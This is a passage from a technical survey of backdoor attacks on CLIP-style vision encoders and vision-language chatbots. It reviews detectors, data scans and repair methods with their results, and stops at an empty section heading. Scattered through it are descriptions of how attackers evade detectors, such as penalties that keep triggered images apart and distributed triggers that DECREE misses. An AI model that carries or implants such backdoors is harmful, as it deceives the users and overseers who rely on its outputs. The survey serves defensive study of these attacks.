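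Gao and colleagues considered an attacker who manipulates the entropy of the predictions, and they report that STRIP withstood this attack. They tested STRIP on small classifiers, and the result may not carry over to CLIP, because STRIP's scores are reversed there.

*DetectViT* (2026) tests a more demanding case, in which the attacker trains the backdoor with a penalty on the signals that the detector measures. The method compares a vision transformer's attention heads as it processes an image. When a patch trigger captures attention completely, the heads become unusually similar because they all converge on the trigger. The method uses a separate signal for blended triggers. The signals are stronger in the later layers, which fits the steering experiments on patch triggers. DetectViT also takes less time per image than competing methods because it needs little more than one pass through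 the model, but the defender must have access to the attention weights. PASTA would be a natural further test because its attention maps are almost normal.

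## Scans of training sets and released models

A defender can audit the training data or the model once, before deployment, whereas screening images has to continue for as long as the model is in use. Whoever trains a model can search the training set for poisoned samples and delete them. Someone who downloads a finished model can search it for a backdoor, even without a suspicious image. Searching the data can't reveal a backdoor that an attacker created by editing the weights, as BadEncoder does.

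### Two populations under one label

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the fact that a poisoned class contains two kinds of image. If an attacker adds a trigger to planes and labels them as birds, the "bird" class consists of many birds and a few marked planes. The network can learn the false label only from the trigger, so it amplifies the trigger's signal in its representations. The method works as follows:

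1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations r_i and subtract their average r̄.
3. Find the direction v along which they vary most.
4. Score each image by ((r_i − r̄) · v)².
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the most poisoned images the defender expects, and retrain.

A small group far from the rest stretches the data along the line between the two groups, so v, the direction of greatest spread, tends to point along that line. When the team added marked plane images to the bird class of CIFAR-10, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The raw pixels showed no usable gap between the groups.

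With 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, the network assigned the attacker's label to about 90% of triggered test images. The method often removed every poisoned image, and retraining brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's.

Tran and colleagues also prove that the method can separate the groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where the μ terms are the groups' averages, ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. For ε = 5%, the averages must be 11σ apart. For 0.01%, the rate that is enough to attack CLIP, they must be 245σ apart. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof no longer guarantees it. CLIP's training data also has no labels by which to divide the images.

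The method can fail even with labels if the representations of poisoned and clean images overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images whose representations lie close to those of ordinary images in the target class. In each test, the defender knew which class contained the 100 poisoned images and selected 135 images as likely poisoned. For most pairs of classes, none of the selected images was poisoned. In the best result, for one pair, the method found about half of the poisoned images.

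*ASSET* (2023) presents a detector intended for several kinds of training, including training without labels. Its tests on labelled data include seven attacks and several other detectors. Of these detectors, Spectral Signatures and activation clustering use representations, STRIP uses the model's outputs, and ABL uses the training loss. The poisoning rates range from 0.05% to 10%, and the lowest is five times the rate that is enough to attack CLIP.

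### Isolated images in CLIP's training data

In their 2025 paper on CLIP's training data, Huang and colleagues search for poisoned images without labels by measuring how crowded each image's representation is. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, draw random batches of 2,048 image-text pairs and measure the distance from each image's representation to its 16th nearest neighbour in the batch. Poisoned images tend to be far from their neighbours.

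This is consistent with the finding that triggered images cluster tightly, because a batch is usually too small to contain more than one of them. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, and a poisoned image is the only one in its batch about 81% of the time. Its nearest neighbours are then clean images, which lie far from the triggered cluster.

The method therefore relies on poisoned images being rare. At a poisoning rate of 10%, each batch contains about 200 of them, and they are one another's neighbours. The AUROC of one version of the detector fell to 0.63 at that rate, but measuring the distance to the 256th neighbour instead raised it to 0.9999.

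That version, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares an image's distance with those of its neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q) / d_k(o),

where d_k is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of image q. If q is 0.6 from its k-th neighbour and each of its neighbours is 0.3 from its own, the score is 2. A score near 1 is normal. A further version, DAO, also adjusts for how many dimensions the data occupies locally.

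The experiments used the 2.3 million pairs of CC3M that were still available. The table compares a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B/16. "Distance" is the plain distance to the 16th nearest neighbour. The "correct captions" attack puts the patch only on images whose captions already mention the target.

| Trigger | ResNet-50: ASR (%) | ResNet-50: AUROC, SLOF | ViT: ASR (%) | ViT: AUROC, SLOF | ViT: AUROC, distance |
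|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 0.999 | 99.8 | 0.964 | 0.985 |
| Blended | 75.9 | 0.999 | 95.8 | 0.884 | 0.997 |
| WaNet | 83.8 | 0.999 | 12.2 | 0.966 | 0.985 |
| Patch, correct captions | 95.0 | 0.971 | 19.0 | 0.715 | 0.692 |

Detection worked for both patch and distributed triggers. Because it worked better with the ResNet, Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet and then training any encoder on what remains. Detection was weaker on poisoned images with correct captions, probably because the captions keep those images closer to ordinary ones. On CC12M, a larger dataset, this attack had an ASR of 91.5% and SLOF's AUROC was 0.897.

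False positives matter less when scanning a training set than when screening images at test time, because losing a small share of the clean images hardly affects the trained model. For the patch trigger on the ResNet, a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned images also flags 0.25% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, the defender would delete about 220 poisoned images and 5,700 clean ones.

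The team went much further and deleted the 10% of the data with the highest DAO scores, then retrained the ResNet model. The ASR of the patch attack fell from 100% to zero, and clean accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Only two of the nine attacks tested kept an ASR above 1%: one that used a colour filter as a trigger (9.6%) and one that combined three triggers with different targets (15.0%). The clean accuracies are far below those of widely used CLIP models, so these results don't show how much accuracy a strong model would lose.

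The scan takes 15 minutes on four graphics cards, but it first requires about 100 GPU-hours of training on the suspect data. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds a penalty on the SLOF score to the training loss, and detection improved slightly. They point out that an attacker who only poisons data can't change the training loss. A more realistic way to evade the scan would be to choose images and captions that fall in crowded regions, and the results for correctly captioned poison suggest this could work.

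### Concentrated attention in fine-tuning data

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, deal with the smaller datasets that adapt a vision-language chatbot to a task. Their filter, BYE, measures attention instead of distances between representations. The defender first fine-tunes the chatbot on the suspect data, including any poison. BYE then takes the attention weights a_t that the chatbot gives to each part t of a training image as it begins its answer, and computes their entropy in each layer:

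H = −Σ a_t log a_t.

LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 parts. The entropy of attention over these parts is 6.36 if attention is spread evenly, and 3.87 if half of it goes to one part and the rest is spread evenly. Training images with a patch trigger should therefore have unusually low attention entropy.

BYE doesn't know in advance which layers show the difference. For each layer, it fits two bell curves to the entropies of all samples and computes

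separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ and σ are the curves' means and standard deviations. It keeps the layers where the separation is large, averages each sample's entropy over them and again divides the samples into two groups. The defender deletes the group with lower entropy and repeats the fine-tuning on the rest. Rong and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, with normal performance on clean tasks.

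BYE needs no clean reference data, but it has two likely weaknesses. It is based on how patch triggers behave, and WaNet and PASTA can succeed in image classifiers while leaving attention maps almost normal. Also, a question about one small object may concentrate attention without any trigger. If this happens in enough clean samples for a layer to pass the separation test, BYE will divide a clean dataset in two and delete useful samples. BYE measures the language model's attention, so low entropy doesn't show that the image encoder has a backdoor.

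### Searching an encoder for a trigger

A user who has only a finished encoder can try trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to encoders in a method called DECREE, which researchers still use as a baseline. InverTune also uses trigger inversion, as the first step of a repair.

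They first tested how much the result of scanning a classifier built on a backdoored encoder depends on the classifier's classes. They backdoored an encoder, with a picture of the house number "one" as the target, and trained three classifiers on top of it. Neural Cleanse flags a classifier as backdoored if its anomaly score exceeds 2. The house-number classifier scored 2.18, but the animal-and-vehicle classifier scored 1.23 and the road-sign classifier 1.49, so Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in both.

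DECREE needs no target because it relies on a different property of the backdoor. On a clean encoder, adding the trigger to 1,024 unrelated images raised their average similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. On a backdoored one, it rose from 0.24 to 0.99. DECREE therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes the representations of different images almost identical. For a pattern t and a mask m, the altered image is

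x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · t,

where m is 1 for a pixel that stays as it was and 0 for one that the pattern replaces. The search minimises the replaced share of the image, subject to an average cosine of at least 0.99 between the altered images. DECREE calls the encoder backdoored if the replaced share is below 10%. (As printed, the paper's formula minimises m, which would favour large patterns. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reproduces the method with 1 − m, which must be the intended quantity.)

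Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It caught 330 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders with captions as the target. The team suggests that triggered images cluster less tightly when the attacker uses many different captions. Each scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

DECREE doesn't need images from the training set, although the BackdoorIDS paper objects that it does. It separated clean from backdoored encoders about as well with images from another dataset, and it was tested on CLIP without access to CLIP's training data. A more serious limitation is that all 444 encoders were ResNets, not vision transformers. The team also kept only backdoored encoders whose backdoors were strong, requiring an ASR of at least 99% for attacks with a target picture.

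### Triggers that DECREE misses

DECREE failed to detect CTRL, whose faint trigger covers the whole image. The smallest pattern it found replaced about 23% of the image, well above the 10% limit. DECREE's mask replaces pixels, so it has to cover a large area to imitate a trigger that changes every pixel. DECREE also missed the attack by Saha and colleagues, which uses a patch but had an attack success rate below 10% in this test.

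The results do not show whether the detector would find WaNet. Feng and colleagues tried to implant WaNet and another distributed trigger in an encoder, but each reached an attack success rate (ASR) of only about 10%, so they had no working backdoor to scan for. They concluded that such triggers hardly work on self-supervised encoders. This does not hold for CLIP, where Huang and colleagues later reached an ASR of 83.8% with WaNet.

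An attacker can also train the encoder with a penalty that keeps triggered images apart. The table shows averages over ten encoders for each penalty strength.

| Strength of penalty | ASR (%) | Replaced share of image (%) | Detected at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 8.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.9 | 14.0 | No |
| 2 | 31.0 | 27.6 | No |

Evading DECREE this way lowers the attack's success rate, but an attack that works 70% of the time is still dangerous. The penalty is also crude, because it pushes triggered images apart while the rest of the loss pulls them all towards one target. Scattering attacks such as Drupe have less of this conflict.

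### AMDET and triggers in text

AMDET, the method in *Assimilation Matters* (December 2025), finds only triggers in text, which DECREE can't find. It scans the text encoders of CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer captions) and SigLIP for a word or phrase that makes the encoder ignore the rest of the prompt. The attacker's target is a text embedding in half of the tests and an image embedding in the other half. The trigger is never in an image, so the results provide no direct evidence about backdoors in image encoders.

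AMDET relies on "feature assimilation". When a prompt contains the trigger, the output vectors of all its tokens become very similar, with an average cosine of typically around 0.8. The paper attributes this to the shift of attention towards the trigger. Suppose every token gives a share α of its attention to the trigger and the rest to itself, and all value vectors have the same length and are at right angles. The cosine between two tokens' attention outputs is then

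α² / (α² + (1 − α)²),

which is 0.5 for α = 0.5 and 0.99 for α = 0.9.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because tokens in clean prompts also give most of their attention to a single token, the start marker. The paper's proof assumes that the start marker, unlike the trigger, has a small value vector compared with other tokens, so attending to it adds little to a token. The assumption is plausible, but much of the result depends on it.

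Words are discrete, so a search can't adjust them gradually as it would adjust pixels. AMDET therefore searches for a vector v in the space of token embeddings and inserts it after the start marker of 4,000 ordinary prompts. It minimises a loss with three terms:

L(v) = −A(P + v) + λ · cos(f(P), f(P + v)) + γ · cos(f(P + v), f_ref(P + v)).

Here P is a prompt, P + v is the same prompt with the vector inserted, f is the suspect encoder, and A is the similarity among the prompt's tokens. The first term makes the tokens alike, and the second moves the prompt away from its original meaning. The third steers the search toward a vector to which the suspect encoder responds differently from f_ref, an official release or earlier version that the defender assumes is clean.

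AMDET needs this reference model. Without the third term, it detected none of the backdoored models. The method therefore suits a user who has downloaded somebody's modified CLIP and can compare it with OpenAI's original. It can't be used to check the original in the same way, because the third term is always 1 when a model is its own reference.

The tests covered 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models. In the table, precision is the share of flagged models that had a backdoor, and recall is the true positive rate. Each cell gives the result for a text target, then for an image target. The false positive rates follow from the other figures if each of the six settings had 300 clean models.

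| Text encoder | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.3 / 87.7 | 91.7 / 90.7 | 13 / 13 |
| LongCLIP | 88.3 / 87.9 | 98.0 / 94.7 | 13 / 13 |
| SigLIP | 100 / 100 | 79.7 / 78.7 | 0 / 0 |

The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.90%. Half of the tested models had a backdoor, so precision would be much lower in practice. If one CLIP model in 1,000 had a backdoor, AMDET would also flag about 130 clean ones. The clean models in the test were very similar, since all were copies of three models fine-tuned on the same set of captions. The false positive rate could be quite different for the variety of models that people publish.

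AMDET's recall stayed at 96% or above when an attacker who knew the method trained the backdoor with a penalty on the similarity among tokens. The attack still worked at least 97.5% of the time. Recall also stayed above 90% for triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. A scan takes five to six minutes on one graphics card.

### Telling natural backdoors from implanted ones

Many of AMDET's false positives probably come from what the paper calls natural backdoor features. In OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, which the paper treats as clean, the search also found a vector that overrides the rest of the prompt. With this vector in the prompt, an image generator using the encoder produced nearly the same picture whatever the other words were. The paper compares the effect to universal adversarial perturbations.

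The feature is a weakness of the model, but an attacker may not be able to use it through ordinary prompts. The search can return any vector, including one that doesn't match any token a user could type.

AMDET tells the two kinds apart by examining how the loss changes around v. It moves v in two directions, computes the loss on a grid of points and measures the curvature at each one. The loss usually forms a smooth bowl around an implanted backdoor, so nearly all the curvature values are positive, whereas the surface around a natural feature is irregular. AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of the values are positive and v also has the expected effect on nearly all test prompts.

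The paper's experiment with different limits on CLIP shows how uncertain this test is. With a limit of 60%, AMDET caught every backdoored model, but only 63.4% of the models it flagged had a backdoor. At 80%, recall was 97.3% and precision 75.7%. At 90%, recall fell to 90.1% and precision rose only to 78.4%. The precision at 80% is also well below the 87% in the main results for CLIP, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

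The theory behind the test is incomplete too. According to the paper, training puts an implanted trigger at a minimum of the loss, while a natural trigger does not lie at one. But AMDET's search minimises the same loss in both cases, so if it ran long enough, it should also reach a minimum in a clean model, and the loss surface would curve upwards there too. The test may therefore detect how quickly the search converges, which could depend on its settings. Its results are useful evidence but can't establish that somebody tampered with a model.

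### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues found a possible natural backdoor in the unaltered CC3M dataset when they ranked its images by DAO score. Some of the top-ranked images were notices that an image was no longer available, still paired with the missing picture's caption. Others were similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The cake pictures appeared 798 times, or in about 0.03% of the dataset, which is three times the poisoning rate sufficient for a deliberate attack. As in poisoned data, one visual pattern always occurs with one text.

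To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, the team started from one of the cake pictures and searched for a pattern that moves any image towards that caption. On their own CLIP model, trained on CC3M, the pattern made 92.38% of ImageNet test images match the caption. On a public ResNet-50 model from the OpenCLIP project, it did so for 98.92%.

As a control, they searched for patterns that would make images match "a photo of great white shark". The two patterns they found worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. So the search doesn't produce an equally strong pattern for every caption, which supports the claim that the cake is special.

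However, the cake search started from a picture of a cake, whereas the control started from random pixels. An image with a cake pasted over it may match a caption about a cake simply because the model recognises the cake. A fairer control would start from a picture of a shark, or another object that appears in CC3M with varied captions. The decisive test would be to delete the 798 images, retrain the model and see whether the cake still works as a trigger.

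The link to the public model is also less direct than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that the backdoor in CC3M is present in an OpenCLIP model, but that model was trained on CC12M, a different dataset. The team counted the cakes only in CC3M. CC12M may well contain the same pictures, and the high success rate is consistent with this. The evidence for the repeated images is solid, but the evidence that they created a backdoor in the public model is only suggestive. Nothing indicates that anyone added the images deliberately.

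### Evidence from public models

None of these studies reports a confirmed malicious backdoor in a publicly released vision foundation model. However, none scanned a broad sample of released models, so their results are weak evidence about how common such backdoors are. Feng and colleagues built or trained their backdoored encoders themselves, Huang and colleagues tested one public model for one caption, and *Assimilation Matters* looked for natural features in OpenAI's text encoder. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had poisoned the web training datasets they examined, but their search was also limited.

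A systematic scan could set an upper limit. Suppose a defender scans 300 randomly chosen encoders with a detector that catches 99% of backdoors of a certain type, and it flags none. If a share p of all encoders had such a backdoor, the probability of this result would be

(1 − 0.99p)³⁰⁰,

which is 5% when p is about 1%. The defender could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of encoders have a backdoor of that type.

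At DECREE's false positive rate of two in 111, a scan of 300 clean encoders would flag about five. Determining whether a flagged encoder has a backdoor would require more evidence, such as poisoned samples in the training data or a clean version of the same model for comparison. Publishers of released models often provide neither. The limit would also apply only to triggers that the detector can find, and DECREE misses CTRL and probably other distributed triggers. The weight test by Karayalçin and colleagues can find some distributed triggers without any images, but it requires a classifier.

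## Trials of repair and purification

A user who suspects a backdoor may prefer to repair the model because pretraining a replacement is expensive. If the user knew the trigger, removing a single direction from the weights might be enough, as it was for most of the image classifiers in the steering experiments. The defences in the table work without knowledge of the trigger, but their other requirements differ widely.

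| Defence | When it acts | Access | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP, SafeCLIP | During pretraining | The whole training process | The possibly poisoned training set |
| Fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, PAR | After training | The weights of both CLIP encoders | 250,000 to 500,000 clean image-caption pairs |
| InverTune | After training | The weights of both CLIP encoders | 50,000 clean images and a list of class names |
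| GARD | After training | The weights of both CLIP encoders | 20,000 clean, labelled images |
| ZIP, SampDetox | At test time | The image and a pretrained image generator | None |
| CleanSight | At test time | The attention weights inside a vision-language chatbot | About 200 clean examples |

### Protecting the pretraining run

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP protect a CLIP model while it trains on data that may be poisoned. According to *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024), RoCLIP regularly inserts a training step that uses altered images and takes captions from a changing pool. This sometimes separates a triggered image from its false caption, for example a street photograph from a caption about bananas. SafeCLIP sorts the pairs into a safe and a risky group, matches images with captions only in the safe group, and enlarges that group as training proceeds.

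Singh and colleagues adapted RoCLIP to fine-tune backdoored models. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a blended noise pattern from 99.4% to 1.5%, but a noise patch still succeeded 75.1% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. RoCLIP was designed for training from scratch, so this is a weak test of it. In the BadCLIP++ experiments, RoCLIP barely weakened the attack, and SafeCLIP stopped it only by ruining the model's clean accuracy.

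### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

The simplest repair continues CLIP's ordinary training on pairs that the defender knows to be clean. The difficulty is that the loss never involves a triggered image. Consider a toy encoder with the output

f = w · c + b · t,

where c describes the image's content and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss with respect to b is the gradient with respect to f multiplied by t, so it is zero for every clean image. However long the training lasts, b stays the same, and so does the backdoor. In a real encoder the same weights process the content and the trigger. Clean training therefore does change how the encoder represents triggered images, but only as a side effect.

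Wang and colleagues isolated this effect by running GARD with only its clean-data loss. The ASR fell from 99.94% to 99.90% for BadCLIP and from 99.56% to 73.87% for BadVision. Fine-tuning the same type of encoder on 500,000 pairs instead of 20,000 images left an ASR of 0.12% for BadEncoder but 89.61% for BadCLIP. The side effect is therefore sometimes enough to disable a backdoor, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't rely on it. In the SAM2 experiments, clean fine-tuning even strengthened the backdoor with point and box prompts.

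Most of the other repair methods try to make up for the missing triggered images.

### CleanCLIP and its random alterations

CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model with the loss

L = L_CLIP + λ · L_aug.

The first term is CLIP's usual loss on clean image-caption pairs. The second trains each encoder separately. It pulls the representations of an image and a heavily altered copy together and pushes those of other images away, and it does the same for captions. If an alteration happens to resemble the trigger, the encoder learns to ignore the trigger, and in the toy encoder t would no longer be zero.

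Singh and colleagues argue that CleanCLIP works only on triggers that resemble the alterations it makes to images. They compared the usual noise-pattern triggers with stripes, triangles and overlaid text in a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet in per cent. PAR is their own method.

| Trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
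| Noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
| Blended noise | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Blended stripes | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 |
| Blended triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 |
| Overlaid text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 |

Two further tests support the explanation. Increasing λ lowered clean accuracy but barely changed the ASR of the striped patch, so the second term was not simply too weak. When the team added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations, CleanCLIP could remove the blended stripes but still not the text. The explanation fits RoCLIP less well, although RoCLIP uses the same alterations. It reduced the ASR of the blended stripes to 7.0% but failed on the ordinary noise patch.

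### PAR: moving away from the poisoned model

PAR, short for "perturb and recover", doesn't try to imitate the trigger. It pushes the model away from its poisoned state and relies on clean pairs to restore its abilities. Write f for the image encoder under repair and f_P for the poisoned original, both with outputs of length 1. PAR measures the average squared distance between their representations of n clean images,

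S = (1/n) Σ ‖f(x) − f_P(x)‖²,

and computes the same quantity for the text encoder. It then minimises

L = L_CLIP − L_pert,

where L_pert is the average of the two distances. A distance stops counting once it exceeds a limit τ, and from then on training mainly restores clean performance.

The push is large. S equals 2 minus twice the average cosine, so the default limit of 2.15 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.08 between the old and new representations of the same clean image. Zero-shot classification can still work because the text encoder changes too, but a classifier or chatbot trained on the old encoder's output would probably need retraining. The tests on classification and retrieval don't measure this problem.

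A large distance also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Multiplying the outputs of both encoders by −1 would give S its maximum value of 4 without changing the similarity between any image and caption, including a triggered image and the attacker's caption. The evidence for PAR is therefore experimental. It had a lower ASR than CleanCLIP in every row of the table except WaNet, where both reached zero. Their clean accuracy was similar, at 53 to 54%. But PAR's ASR for the striped patch was 42.4%, and 50.1% on a vision transformer, which is too high to count as a successful repair.

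Singh and colleagues also replaced the clean data with synthetic images and captions. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, the ASR of the striped patch on the vision transformer fell to 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 59.8% to 48.0%. Using synthetic pairs would mean the defender doesn't have to find trustworthy data. The low ASR doesn't show that synthetic data is better at removing backdoors, because raising τ also lowers both ASR and clean accuracy.

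### InverTune: reconstructing a trigger

InverTune, which Sun and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, first looks for the attacker's target and a working trigger, then uses both to repair the model.

The first step searches for one perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. InverTune applies it to clean images and counts how often the model predicts each class y, before and after. It takes the class with the largest increase as the target:

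target = argmax_y [P_after(y) − P_before(y)].

In a CLIP model with a BadCLIP backdoor targeting the mushroom class, the perturbation raised the share of mushroom predictions by 97.23 percentage points. The class with the next-largest gain, agaric (a kind of mushroom), rose by 2.13 points. The margin was much smaller for WaNet, where mushroom gained 26.38 points and agaric 25.99.

The second step reconstructs a trigger for this target. Like DECREE, it searches for a pattern and a mask that replace part of an image. The loss is a weighted sum of four terms. One moves the altered image towards the target's caption and away from those of other classes. The others keep the representation close to the original, preserve the image's appearance and keep the mask small. The reconstructed trigger need not look like the real one. For the six attacks tested, the reconstructed triggers had an ASR of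 75.58 to 90.81%, somewhat lower than that of the original triggers.

The third step finds the neurons that react to the reconstructed trigger. For each layer, InverTune compares the average activations μ on clean and triggered images:

difference = ‖μ_clean − μ_triggered‖ / ‖μ_clean‖.

It keeps layers whose difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean of all layers. Within them it divides the neurons into two clusters and selects the one that reacts more strongly. It then trains only the selected neurons, with the loss

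L = Σ (a_clean − a_triggered)² + β · ‖S_new − S_old‖²,

where a is a neuron's activation and S holds the similarities between clean images and captions. The first term makes the neurons react to a triggered image as they do to a clean one, and the second preserves normal behaviour. This step takes 200 updates and one batch of 64 clean images.

For BadCLIP on a ResNet-50, InverTune selected only the last of four stages. On a ViT-B/32 it selected the fourth and fifth of 12 layers, although He and colleagues traced patch triggers in CLIP mainly to attention heads in the last layer. Their measures differ because InverTune counts any shift in a layer's activations, whether or not the layer contributes directly to the final representation.

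### What InverTune achieves

The abstract reports that InverTune reduces the average ASR by 97.87% and clean accuracy by only 3.07%. Both figures match the percentage-point drops in a single experiment, BadCLIP on the ResNet-50 with ImageNet, where the ASR fell from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. Averaged over all six attacks on ImageNet, the ASR fell by 89.88 points, from 90.22% to 0.34%, and clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The average ASR reduction is smaller mainly because some attacks were weaker to begin with, so the correction counts little against the method.

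A test with deliberately wrong targets shows how much depends on the first step.

| Class given to InverTune | ASR after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| Mushroom (the real target) | 0.49 |
| Agaric | 0.97 |
| Maillot | 49.38 |
| Cardigan | 57.56 |
| Bee | 78.88 |

The defender's list need not include the attacker's exact target, because a closely related class is enough. Using an unrelated class leaves most of the backdoor in place.

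Reconstructing the trigger also matters. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and repaired the model with the perturbation from the first step, an average ASR of 53.21% remained. This result fits poorly with the paper's theorem that the perturbation is "functionally equivalent" to the trigger. The proof assumes that moving along the backdoor's direction is the easiest way to cause an error. If so, the search should find the attacker's target class, but two inputs can lead to the same class and still activate different neurons.

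InverTune reduced a clean CLIP model's accuracy only slightly, from 59.69% to about 59.1%. It also handled four backdoors in one model, but needed a second round because three of them still had an ASR above 20% after the first.

### GARD: probing without a target

GARD skips the search for a target and relies on the finding that a perturbation with roughly the trigger's spatial form can expose a backdoor.

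GARD uses two kinds of perturbation. The global one changes every pixel by at most ε:

δ* = argmax_{|δ| ≤ ε} [1 − s(f(x + δ), f(x))],

where s is cosine similarity. The local one pastes a patch p into the image, an operation written P(x, p):

p* = argmax_p [1 − s(f(P(x, p)), f(x))].

Both searches look for whatever moves the image's representation furthest, in any direction.

The team tested the idea by applying both probes to 256 images in two models, one backdoored with BadVision, which uses a distributed trigger, and the other with BadCLIP, which uses a patch. The target class was again mushroom. The table shows how many percentage points each probe added to the target's probability, compared with the probe's random starting point, and how the target ranked among the 1,000 ImageNet classes by increase in probability.

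| Backdoor | Global probe | Local probe |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision | 30.61 points, 1st | 0.03 points, 218th |
| BadCLIP | 0.11 points, 147th | 3.43 points, 1st |

The result for BadVision is notable because that attack trains the encoder to respond normally to perturbations other than the trigger. The local probe also worked for BadCLIP, although the probe differed from the real trigger in size and position. However, a gain of 3.43 points is small, and the experiment covers only one model of each kind. It also doesn't test a clean encoder, which would show whether mushroom is an easy class to reach even without a backdoor.

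The repair alternates between finding new perturbations and training the model to undo their effect. For each kind of perturbation q, the realignment loss is

L_q = (1/n) Σ [1 − s(f(x_q), z)],

where x_q is the perturbed image and z is the current representation of the clean image, held fixed. If z could move, the encoder might lower the loss by shifting the clean representation towards the perturbed one. The complete loss is

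L = L_CLIP + 0.8 · L_global + 0.8 · L_local.

Removing one part at a time confirmed that the two probes have different functions. Without the global part, the ASR after repair was 36.63% for BadVision and 0.31% for BadCLIP. Without the local part, it was 0.97% for BadVision and 99.84% for BadCLIP.

### GARD against the other repairs

Wang and colleagues applied five repairs to the same backdoored CLIP models. The table shows the ASR in per cent. The last row for each encoder gives the clean accuracy averaged over the six attacks. SIG is an older attack whose trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

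| Encoder and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNets | 99.92 | 44.09 | 31.46 | 41.16 | 6.10 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 99.86 | 75.71 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| ViT-B/32, SIG | 99.55 | 22.81 | 7.96 | 43.16 | 9.91 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B/32, BadEncoder | 99.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/32, BadCLIP | 99.94 | 89.61 | 77.48 | 19.59 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
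| ViT-B/32, BadVision | 99.56 | 38.14 | 18.35 | 11.81 | 55.70 | 0.63 |
| ViT-B/32, average clean accuracy | 60.9 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-50, BadNets | 99.47 | 35.55 | 21.95 | 0.97 | 5.61 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50, Blended | 99.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, SIG | 98.22 | 5.67 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 4.86 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50, BadEncoder | 98.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.01 |
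| ResNet-50, BadCLIP | 99.38 | 89.68 | 19.97 | 2.50 | 6.06 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, BadVision | 84.71 | 11.49 | 28.74 | 2.10 | 33.45 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, average clean accuracy | 57.3 | 55.1 | 52.5 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 54.0 |

GARD is the only method with an attack success rate below 1% in all 12 cases. Its average clean accuracy is also the highest of the repaired models on the vision transformer, but slightly lower than that of plain fine-tuning on the ResNet.

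Results for older methods vary considerably between papers. For BadCLIP on the ViT-B/32, PAR left an ASR of 18.2% in Singh and colleagues' experiments, 19.59% here, and 76.37% in Sun and colleagues' experiments. InverTune left 0.17% in its own paper and 4.70% here. Each team trained its own backdoored models and chose its own settings for rival methods, so small differences between defences are weak evidence that one works better than another.

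A low ASR also doesn't prove that the representation has recovered. After GARD's repair, the average cosine similarity between the representations of clean and triggered versions of an image was 0.993 for BadCLIP. For BadVision, it rose from 0.548 to only 0.817. The zero-shot classifier no longer labels triggered images as mushrooms, but their representations remain displaced. A chatbot that uses the encoder's detailed output might still describe them wrongly, and the experiments don't include one.

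### Unequal data

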